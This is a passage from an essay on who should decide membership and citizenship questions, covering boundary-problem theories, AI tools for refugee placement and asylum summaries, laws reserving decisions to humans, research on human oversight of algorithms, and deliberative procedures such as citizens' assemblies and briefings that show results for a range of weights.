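Michael Walzer and David Miller defend the right of an existing community to choose its members. Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a community without control over admissions couldn't preserve its way of life. Miller adds that democracy works better when voters trust each other, and that a shared national identity helps them do so. On Miller's view, citizens should decide the bill. Walzer, however, distinguishes admitting people to the country from making them citizens. He thinks members may decide how many foreigners to let in, but must offer citizenship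 to those they admit to live and work, because otherwise one group rules another. He might therefore consider a ten-year wait for citizenship too long even if every citizen voted for it.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to say what the community's project is and who shares it, and the members disagree. In a later article, *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), Abizadeh argues that nationalism and democratic theory share a flaw. Both justify political power by pointing to the people who live under it, and neither can explain what makes them the right people.

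Joseph Carens argued for open borders in *Aliens and Citizens* (1987). He compared citizenship in a rich country to a feudal privilege because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Open borders would let the nurse's relatives move to the country, but the government could still make newcomers wait ten years for a vote. Carens argues separately that living in a society gradually makes someone a member of it, whatever the law says. This supports the nurse's claim but doesn't settle how long the wait should be.

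*Defining the demos* gives the least demanding answer. It holds that any group may govern itself as long as it doesn't harm outsiders, and that who belongs to the group is arbitrary from a democratic point of view. The group has to extend the vote to outsiders only if it can't otherwise avoid harming them. Citizens could then keep the ten-year rule if they protected foreign residents well enough in other ways. But the two sides in parliament disagree about whether seven years without a vote is itself a harm.

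| Answer | Who would decide the citizenship bill |
|---|---|
| All affected interests (Goodin) | Citizens, foreign residents, relatives abroad and possibly everyone else |
| Coercion (Abizadeh) | Citizens and foreign residents, plus people the border keeps out |
| Shared project (Miller) | Citizens |
| Shared project (Walzer) | Citizens, who may not exclude settled residents for good |
| Open borders (Carens) | No direct answer, though residents gain a claim over time |
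| *Defining the demos* | Citizens, if they don't harm outsiders |

In practice, citizens or their representatives will decide who becomes a member, because current law gives them that power. Some rule is needed, and their vote may be the best available way to set one, but it can't show that they were the right people to vote.

### An analyst with no vote to lose

The boundary problem gives an argument for AI analysis that doesn't apply to most rights questions. Existing members decide who can join them, and they have a stake in the result. Each new citizen slightly dilutes their votes, and a party that expects to do badly among naturalised citizens has a reason to prefer ten years. The nurse can't punish members who ignore her. An AI system has no seat to lose, and its analysis could include people whom the members have an interest in overlooking.

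An analysis of a membership decision can't be neutral if it reports a single total of gains and losses, because any total gives each group a weight, even if that weight is zero. An analyst who counts only citizens has in effect sided with Miller. Including foreign residents moves her towards Abizadeh, and including the whole world moves her towards Goodin. An AI model might also add its own weights, since GPT-4o's choices in tests by Mazeika and colleagues implied different values for lives depending on nationality.

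Giving outsiders a hearing requires less than giving them a vote. A briefing can report that the ten-year rule delays the nurse's vote by three more years and keeps her from bringing her mother to live with her, without weighing either effect. Someone still has to decide whom to include, but mistakes do less harm than they would with votes, since an unnecessary paragraph wastes only a minute of a member's time. If wrongly leaving a group out is nineteen times as bad as wrongly including it, then by the inductive risk formula a 5% chance that the group has a real claim is enough to include it.

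Goodin's principle is therefore much more plausible as a rule about whom to hear than about who votes. Miller could accept a version of it, because he thinks a state owes would-be immigrants reasons for refusing them, but not a vote.

A hearing could still bias the decision. A vivid account of the nurse's life may make members care more about voting and less about ties to the country, just as an opinionated writing assistant moved people's views in the experiments. But leaving the nurse out isn't neutral either, because members already hear far more from citizens than from people who can't vote for them.

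The greater danger is that a model's output will stand in for the views of people nobody has asked. A model can write a page on "the views of foreign residents" in seconds, and those residents can't correct the page or dismiss its author. Many of them live close to parliament, so a committee could invite them to write in their own languages and use AI to translate and sort the letters, keeping the originals available. People who haven't yet moved to the country are harder to ask, and a model's guess about their views may be better than nothing if the briefing labels it as a guess.

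However, a hearing doesn't change who has the power to decide. In 1929, Swiss campaigners submitted a petition for women's suffrage with almost 250,000 signatures. Swiss men didn't vote on the question nationally for another thirty years, and when they did, they rejected it.

### Placing refugees

Governments rarely ask AI to write membership rules, but they already use it when applying them. The best-studied example is an algorithm that recommends where in a country refugees should live, but doesn't decide whether they may stay. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) tested it on past records from the United States and Switzerland.

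The algorithm first predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in every possible location, using facts such as age, education, language and country of origin. A French speaker from Africa, for example, benefits more from her French in a French-speaking canton than in a German-speaking one. Governments usually place families together, so the algorithm next turns the individual predictions into one figure for each family. Bansak and colleagues preferred the chance that at least one member finds work. For a couple with individual chances p and q, this is:

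chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Finally, the algorithm searches for the set of placements that gives the highest average across all families, without sending any location more cases than it can take.

The family formula contains a value judgment, which an invented couple can illustrate:

| | First partner | Second partner | At least one works | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
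| Town A | 60% | 5% | 62% | 32.5% |
| Town B | 40% | 30% | 58% | 35% |

Town A is better if the aim is to make sure the family has an income, but Town B is better if both partners should get a fair chance of a job. Bansak and colleagues also tried the average and other measures, and the predicted gains remained large. But those are total gains, and the choice of measure could still change which town an individual couple ends up in.

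In the American records, 34% of refugees were employed 90 days after arrival under their actual placements, compared with a predicted 48% under the algorithm's placements. In Switzerland, employment in the third year was 15%, compared with a predicted 26%. The higher figures are for placements that never happened, and they may be too high because an algorithm that picks the location with the best forecast will tend to pick some locations where the forecast is too optimistic. Bansak and colleagues said the method needed a randomised trial.

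Switzerland ran a randomized trial of an algorithm that recommends where to place asylum seekers. Officials had traditionally spread them across the 26 cantons to balance population rather than to find the best economic fit, according to Stanford, whose researchers developed the tool. About half the cases in the trial received a recommendation from the algorithm, and the rest followed the usual procedure. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) analyses the first 2,000 cases with three full years of employment records and finds that the algorithm improved employment. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which cases were in which group, so officers can't have produced the result by helping one group more. But because the officers didn't know, the trial doesn't show how they behave when they know that a recommendation comes from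 an algorithm.

This is better evidence of benefit than exists for almost any other AI tool in this area, but it is only about employment. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) describes the algorithm used in the trial as able to maximise employment "or any measured outcome of interest". Living near a cousin, or feeling at home, can't become the goal until somebody measures it. Bansak and colleagues note that the algorithm could take refugees' preferences into account, but governments lacked systematic data on where refugees wanted to live. Because the algorithm maximises employment across all cases, it may also send a refugee somewhere that isn't best for her so that others do better.

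The division of labour in the Swiss arrangement still compares well with that in the citizenship briefing. A public authority had a stated aim and strict quotas for distributing nationalities across cantons, and critics can attack both. In the briefing, a model might set the weight given to foreign residents without anyone being told.

### Summaries in asylum cases

The UK's Home Office uses language models to help asylum officials decide who may stay. An official must judge whether an applicant has good reason to fear persecution, often from an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. One tool summarises the transcript, and another searches official information about conditions in the applicant's country and summarises what it finds.

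The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports pilots of the summary and search tools between May and December 2024. Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies they took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case, roughly 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. In a sample of decisions, reviewers judged quality to be about the same with and without the tools.

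Specialists read every summary before officials could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so the quality result applies only to summaries that passed this check. In everyday use, having a specialist check each summary against a 50-page transcript would use up most of the time saved. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. In a survey that only 26 people answered, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

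None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people in the writing-assistant experiments mostly didn't notice any influence either. The comparison of outcomes isn't much stronger. Officials logged 334 cases with the summarising tool and 95 without it. If they granted about half the claims, the two grant rates would have to differ by around 11 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The Home Office says the pilots were too small to test fully for differences between groups of applicants.

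By November 2025, every asylum official had access to the search tool, and the government planned to fully introduce the summarising tool in the new year. *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), the responsible minister's written answer to Parliament, says that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". That is true of authority, since an official signs every decision. But a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law website, points out that both tools "create new text" for the official to consider instead of only indexing the sources.

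Asylum decisions often depend on whether an official believes the applicant. Suppose a man says early in his interview that police held him for "about a week", and forty pages later in the transcript he says "nine or ten days". A summary could give one figure, give both, or call the account inconsistent. Each version is defensible, but the last makes a refusal more likely, and a refusal may send him back to be tortured.

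### When applying a rule becomes making one

An official deciding whether someone has "good reason to fear persecution" has much more room to change the rule than one counting years of residence. Officials give such words much of their practical meaning through thousands of decisions. When officials become stricter or more lenient, the country's membership policy changes without a vote in parliament.

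Human officials do this too, and they differ widely among themselves. A single tool would make their decisions more consistent, which is an advantage if the tool is accurate, but it would also push them all in the same direction. If a summarising tool raised the refusal rate by three percentage points, the pilot would very probably have missed it. Over 50,000 decisions, that would be 1,500 more refusals. Nobody would have chosen the change, so no minister would have had to defend it.

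Refugee placement affects membership less directly. Under Swiss law, applicants for citizenship are expected to be working or studying, among other conditions, so placing a refugee in a canton where she finds a job may also help her become a citizen. When officials chose employment as the algorithm's goal, they favoured a form of integration that later counts towards citizenship. If they had chosen language skills or friendships with Swiss neighbours instead, some refugees would probably now live elsewhere.

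So reserving only the vote on the citizenship bill for humans protects less than it appears to. Parliament makes most of the choice when the law sets a required number of years, but when the law requires "integration" or "sufficient ties", much of the choice moves to whoever applies those terms and whoever designs the tools they use.

### Could AI systems be members?

Reserving these choices for people is itself a membership rule, because it includes humans in the group that decides and excludes AI systems. Almost everybody accepts this rule now, but human agreement can't fully justify it, for the same reason that a vote by Swiss men couldn't justify excluding Swiss women.

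The answers to the boundary problem don't settle whether AI systems should be members until someone establishes what those systems are like. Goodin's principle would include them only if they have interests. Abizadeh's would include them only if switching off or retraining a model coerces it, which is possible only if the model has a will to override. A being could also have interests without any claim to vote, and most people think this is true of animals.

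Two large AI companies have taken different positions on the moral status of their models. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, as Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), the company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for their own sake. In a draft code of conduct published in September 2026, Microsoft asserts that its models are "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

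Neither document includes AI systems in any electorate. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has interests, which is much weaker than claiming that Claude should vote. Both companies also have a commercial stake in how the public sees their products, so neither is impartial.

Asking the models wouldn't help much, because companies train them how to talk about themselves. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji told the Harvard audience that she had asked an early version of ChatGPT about its implicit biases, and it said it was a white male. A month later, it told her that it was a machine and had no bias or tried to avoid it. She thought the company had given it a "public face". A model trained on Microsoft's code would presumably deny having interests, and one trained on Anthropic's would express uncertainty, whatever the truth was.

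*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* asked 1,061 American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the law should protect various groups. It asked them to assume that some AI can feel pleasure and pain.

| Group | Desired protection | Say that at least some are persons | Would let them sue in some cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| People outside it | 68 | 80% | 71% |
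| Animals | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Respondents wanted slightly less protection for corporations than for sentient AI, yet they were much more willing to call corporations persons and let them sue. They evidently don't base legal status on the capacity to suffer. The survey didn't test whether any AI system is sentient. All its respondents were human, so it records the opinion of existing members.

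Votes for AI systems would also raise a problem that the nurse's vote doesn't, because a company can copy a model a million times and there is no agreed way to decide whether the copies would be one voter or a million. A mistaken decision to admit them could also be hard to undo, since the new voters would take part in any later vote on removing them. A parliament that excludes AI systems now can reconsider next year with roughly the same electorate, which is a practical reason to keep the reservation while their moral status is unresolved.

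## What does the law already reserve to human decision?

Electoral laws give the vote only to people, so they already exclude AI systems, although hardly any of their drafters were thinking of machines. Similarly, most constitutional law divides power among institutions such as parliaments and courts on the assumption that people staff them. A smaller and mostly newer group of rules requires a human to decide, whatever the institution.

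If only parliament may change the residence period for citizenship, a minister can't change it by decree, but members of parliament can still get their analysis from any source, including AI. Similarly, a rule that a person must decide every citizenship application stops a program from refusing an applicant on its own, but it allows an official to refuse one after reading only the program's summary. One way to see how much such a rule protects is to ask whether the authorized decision-maker could adopt an AI-written analysis word for word and still comply.

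### What Germany's parliament must decide itself

Since the 1970s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that parliament must itself decide whatever is essential to people's basic rights, and may not leave it to ministries or officials. In 2003, for example, the Court ruled that school authorities in Baden-Württemberg could not reject a Muslim teacher for wearing a headscarf without a law on the subject. It held that the state's parliament had to weigh the teacher's religious freedom against the interests of pupils and parents, and left open whether such a ban was acceptable. Several states then passed bans. In its 2009 ruling on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Court also named citizenship among the subjects on which the national parliament, the Bundestag, must keep real room to decide.

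The Bundestag would almost certainly comply with the doctrine if it adopted the AI briefing unchanged, because the Court checks whether a statute settles the essential points, not who first wrote them. The Court would probably object to a statute that let the interior ministry apply "whatever residence period its model finds optimal", because parliament would have left the essential point to someone else. A common justification for the doctrine is that parliament debates in public, where the opposition can object. That purpose would be defeated if members adopted the briefing without debating it, even though they would still comply with the doctrine.

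Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, forbids constitutional amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity and the principle that all state authority comes from the people. An amendment that gave an AI system the final say over legislation would very likely be void. But the clause wouldn't apply to a parliament that relies on AI analysis, because doing so doesn't amend the constitution.

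The clause also doesn't settle who the people are. In 1989, the state of Schleswig-Holstein let nationals of six European countries vote in local elections after five years' residence. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the next year, holding that "the people" meant Germans. It added that a legislature could make naturalisation easier if it wanted voters and residents to match. An ordinary majority can therefore change who belongs to the people, even though the constitution permanently protects the people's authority.

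### Advice and authority in American law

US courts have long held that Congress may not give away its power to legislate, although it can let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service tested how this nondelegation doctrine applies to outside advice. Telecommunications carriers pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a private non-profit company projects the fund's expenses each quarter, adds up the carriers' revenue estimates, and submits the figures to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC set the charge at 25.2% for early 2022.

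The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given its power to the FCC and that the FCC had given it to the company. In June 2025 the Court rejected both claims, six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court found that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that the FCC could review and revise the company's projections.

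The FCC can leave its power to revise unused, however. The charge is roughly the fund's projected expenses divided by the carriers' projected revenue, so once the FCC accepts both figures, it has little left to decide. Under its own rules, the projections count as approved if it does nothing for fourteen days. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, the Court relied on the FCC's ultimate decision-making power, even if the company made recommendations.

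An agency that adopted an AI-written analysis unchanged would therefore probably not breach the doctrine, as long as it could have rejected the analysis. Courts might treat an AI briefing differently, though, because the company made projections under detailed rules, whereas a briefing may also include judgments about how much weight to give people's interests. Courts might also become more permissive, since Venable reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to doubt that a distinct ban on delegating to private bodies is viable.

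The major questions doctrine limits what agencies may do without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to push electricity generation away from coal nationwide. Caputo explains the doctrine as requiring Congress itself to authorise major policy choices, in terms the public can attribute to it. But Congress could satisfy the doctrine by passing an AI-written climate bill that no member had read. Since *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), federal courts have treated its presiding officers' signatures as conclusive proof of what Congress passed.

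The US government may not hire contractors to perform "inherently governmental" functions, which a 1998 statute defines as those so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving officials advice, opinions or recommendations. A consultant may therefore write an agency's briefing, and presumably an AI model may too.

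White House guidance from 2011 is stricter. It warns agencies not to let a contractor's work come so close to the final product that it effectively pre-empts the officials' own decision. An official who signed a consultant's analysis unchanged could well be ignoring that warning. The warning less clearly covers an official who uses licensed software, because she can say she did the work herself. The guidance also doesn't bind Congress.

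### Rules that require a person

Rules that require a human decision have spread quickly. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed such a right, often in ethics guidelines rather than binding law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and cases where a law permits automation.

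The article covers decisions about a particular person, such as the nurse's application, but not the citizenship bill, which sets a rule for everybody. The word "solely" could also let an agency avoid the article by having an official sign whatever the computer produced. European regulators have tried to prevent this by insisting that human involvement be more than token.

In December 2023 the European Court of Justice greatly widened the article's reach. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely an applicant was to repay a loan, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank couldn't explain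 the score.

Under that ruling, whether an analysis counts as a decision depends on how people use it. If officials nearly always refused applicants with low "integration scores", a court could treat the score itself as the decision to refuse. But the ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and it concerns scores for individuals, not summaries of policy arguments.

A German law that took effect in 2017 allows a computer to issue an administrative decision without human involvement only if a statute permits it and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgment. Under this rule, software could count the nurse's years of residence, but it could not decide alone whether her ties to the country were sufficient. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its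 own rules without the agency's control. Both rules leave some value judgments to people, but an official can comply with them by approving a model's draft decision.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, systems that help judges interpret facts and law, and systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. The list does not name citizenship applications. It also does not cover systems that brief members of parliament, because a vote on a bill is neither an election nor a referendum.

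Under the EU AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and switch them off. Public authorities that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act's preamble states that in courts "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty itself, and the quoted words cover only the final decision.

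The Act also exempts a listed system that performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, provided it doesn't profile individuals. A company selling a tool like the Home Office's interview summariser to an EU country might claim this exemption, since summarising comes before deciding. Any dispute would then be largely about whether the summary materially influences the outcome, which the officials who use it can't easily tell.

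These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cobalt. That law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the date for this list to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. For systems already in service by that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030. An asylum office that installs a tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

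### Is there a good reason for a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examines what could justify such a right when the state grants benefits to individuals or uses force against them. He considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society, and concludes that none of them supports a general right. People already shape a machine's decisions by choosing its data and goal, so he sees a demand for a human decision as a demand about when a person gets involved.

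Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into the result. But he argues that a rule must be judged by all the cases it affects, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions.

A short calculation shows how review can backfire. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

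e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a machine makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors fixes 60. If she also reverses 10% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 90 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 130. In this example, she reduces the total only if she reverses fewer than about 6.7% of the correct decisions. That limit falls as the machine gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to reverse by mistake.

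Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Courts could enforce this right, which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. But he would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision involves a moral judgment. That exception would keep choices about rights and membership with people. It also creates a problem for the routine cases he has in mind, because deciding whether thousands of applicants have "sufficient ties" is both high-volume work and a moral judgment.

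### Can people do the overseeing?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, asked whether human oversight works as lawmakers expect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the kind of human involvement they emphasised.

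| Emphasis | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Token human involvement is enough to avoid the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

People tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police checking matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms, but mostly to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer doesn't solve the problem, and in some studies it made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it.

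Green thinks the task of checking an algorithm is itself part of the problem. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and direct blame at people with little power. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and sold the system were mainly responsible.

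Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores when sentencing as long as the scores weren't determinative. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But risk scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences. The same problem arises when officials promise that AI will inform their decisions without affecting them.

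Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. If a decision needed much discretion and the algorithm was untrustworthy, people would decide alone. If the decision needed little discretion and the algorithm was reliable, the agency could rely mostly on the algorithm. In cases between these, people would decide unless experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, showed that the algorithm improved human decisions. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

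His case against treating oversight as quality control is strong but incomplete. Most of his evidence concerns predictions about individuals and predates officials' use of language models. He also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors. And even if people correct errors poorly, that doesn't defeat the arguments from authority. Under those arguments, parliament would keep the vote on phone searches even if its members never improved on a model's answer.

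Members of parliament can refuse the briefing, so Green's complaint about scapegoats applies less to them than to a junior asylum official. His remedy is also harder to apply to parliament, because no experiment can show which residence period is better.

### When courts look behind the signature

Most of these laws protect someone's power to say no at the end. They leave open who words the question, lists the options and frames the considerations. The SCHUFA ruling and the 2011 guidance on contractors are partial exceptions, and some older rules, written without AI in mind, go further.

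US agencies can lose in court because they overlooked an option. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had arrived as children work and protected them from deportation. The acting homeland security secretary had relied on the attorney general's opinion that the programme was illegal. The Court read the attorney general's objections as applying to benefits such as work permits, and held that she should at least have considered keeping the protection from deportation without those benefits. If an agency rather than parliament had set the citizenship rule, a court might have set it aside for overlooking the seven-year option.

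American law also governs the reasons agencies give for their decisions. *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) requires a court to judge an agency's action by the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so lawyers can't supply better ones later. An older case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), comes closer to requiring that those reasons be the official's own. In that dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the secretary of agriculture had to consider it himself. When the case returned in 1941, however, the Court said that nobody should have questioned him about how he had studied the record or whom he had consulted. An official who signs an AI-written decision without reading it breaks the 1936 rule, but the 1941 ruling makes the violation very hard to prove.

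Referendum law sometimes protects the question and the facts. Before Britain's 2016 vote on EU membership, the government proposed to ask whether the country should "remain a member of the European Union", with yes or no as the answers. The Electoral Commission, which by law must comment on the wording of referendum questions, tested the proposed question and found a risk that people would see it as favouring one side. Parliament added "or leave the European Union" and replaced yes and no with the two outcomes.

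In 2016, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a proposal to stop taxing some married couples more heavily than unmarried ones. The government had told them that the extra tax affected about 80,000 two-income couples, but the true figure was about 454,000. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote because the faulty analysis could have changed the outcome, even though the right body had made the decision by the right procedure. That case involved a wrong number and a close result, and a briefing that was accurate but slanted would be much harder to challenge.

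None of these protections depends on whether a person or a machine did the analysis. They are weakest for ordinary legislation, which is how parliaments settle many questions about rights and membership. Congress could end DACA by statute without considering any alternative. Germany is a partial exception. In 2010 its Constitutional Court struck down the benefit rates for unemployed people and their families, although it didn't find the amounts plainly too low. Parliament had set younger children's rates at 60% of a single adult's without investigating what children need, and the court ordered a new calculation that people could follow.

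German members of parliament also have some protection against being rushed. In July 2023 Thomas Heilmann, an opposition member, complained that he didn't have time to properly study a long and heavily amended bill on heating systems before the planned vote. The Constitutional Court stopped the Bundestag from voting that week, because a member's rights may include enough time to form an opinion, not only the chance to vote. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged in September.

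## Which procedures keep more of the choice with people?

Germany's Constitutional Court gave members more time when it postponed the vote on the heating bill, but it didn't change what they had to read. Other procedures change the analysis itself, or what people do before and after they read it.

### Settling the criteria first

The experiments with risk scores and chatbots suggest that an analysis can change how people weigh values without anyone noticing. To guard against this, each member could write down her w, the weight she gives to voting relative to ties, before she reads the citizenship briefing. If her w has changed by the day of the vote, she can ask herself why.

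Ireland has tried something like this collectively. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 people chosen by lot and chaired by a judge spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the constitution's ban on abortion, which applied unless the woman's life was at risk. Of those voting, 87% opposed keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be legal for any reason, mostly up to a time limit. In the May 2018 referendum, 66% of voters supported repeal. Parliament had set the assembly's subject, and experts advised on which speakers and papers the members should get, but the members questioned the speakers and had the draft ballot paper changed before voting.

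Citizens can agree on a principle without controlling whether the state acts on it or what wording voters see. In 2013, an earlier Irish body of 66 citizens and 33 politicians considered a membership question and voted by 78% to let Irish citizens living abroad vote for the president, but they still could not vote in the presidential elections of 2018 and 2025. A later assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead proposed a weaker text, under which the state would "strive" to support care within families, and 74% of voters rejected it in March 2024.

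It also matters who can be drawn in the lottery. Members of the abortion assembly had to be eligible to vote in a referendum, and in Ireland only citizens are eligible. An assembly chosen the same way to consider the citizenship bill would exclude the nurse.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gave the public a narrower role. NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. From 2002 it convened a Citizens Council of 30 lay people to advise on questions of principle. In 2003 the council opposed valuing health more at some ages than others, but said age could count when it affected how well a treatment worked. NICE adopted that view. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", which would allow extra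 spending to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE rejected the rule and explained in 2008 that it also had to consider the anonymous patients who would go without care.

NICE itself chose the questions, the unit of measurement and the usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, and its committees appraised each drug. This technical-looking limit determines how much one patient must gain before the health service spends money that could have helped another. Still, NICE had to reject the rule of rescue in public and give a reason, whereas a model that applies its own weights without disclosing them does neither.

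Setting criteria first has the same problem as Christiano's division of labour, because people need some of the analysis before they can weight the criteria. The Irish members heard evidence before they voted. Members of parliament could record provisional weights, read the briefing, and then give a reason for any change.

### Opposed briefs and missing voices

Once the analysis begins, a parliament can protect the wording and the list of options by asking for more than one version. One model could write the best case for five years and another the best case for ten. Competing frames tend to weaken each other, so members who read both cases should be harder to steer than members who read only one.

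Members may not read the two briefs impartially, though. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. A member who favours ten years may therefore see the brief arguing for ten years as the neutral one.

Opposed briefs also tend to leave out whatever neither side wants, so someone should be assigned to look for what is missing. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a trial of this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. An AI tool transcribed the discussion live and generated comments from the viewpoint of absent stakeholders. Participants and facilitators said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but they also found some comments too general and worried about relying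 on AI to imagine other people's views. The assembly was too small to show whether such comments change decisions, but comments written for the nurse would probably be too general as well. A model asked to speak for her would give the concerns of a typical foreign nurse, which may include none of her own.

People may also discount a view because a machine delivers it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Korean participants. Each group had three senior members in the majority and one junior member in the minority. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied. In another version, the AI paraphrased the juniors' private messages and mixed them with its own to hide who had written what. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because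 the seniors discounted what seemed to come from a machine. If a committee used AI to merge foreign residents' letters into one statement, readers could discount it for the same reason.

### Results for a range of weights

A briefing can leave w open, as it can the weight given to non-citizens, and show which option is best at each value. It can also show how much a missing option matters. On the invented scale used for the two ways of changing a vote, the five-year rule gains 10 points of voting and loses 6 points of ties compared with the ten-year rule. Suppose a seven-year rule would gain 6 and lose 2. With ten years at zero, the scores are:

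five years: 10w − 6

seven years: 6w − 2

Seven years beats ten if w is above one-third, and five years beats seven if w is above 1.

| Member's w | Best of five and ten years | Best of five, seven and ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Ten | Ten |
| 0.33 to 0.6 | Ten | Seven |
| 0.6 to 1 | Five | Seven |
| Above 1 | Five | Five |

A member whose w is 0.5 would vote for ten years after the original briefing but seven after this one. A member whose w is 0.8 would switch from five years to seven. Neither has changed her values or her forecast for the two original options.

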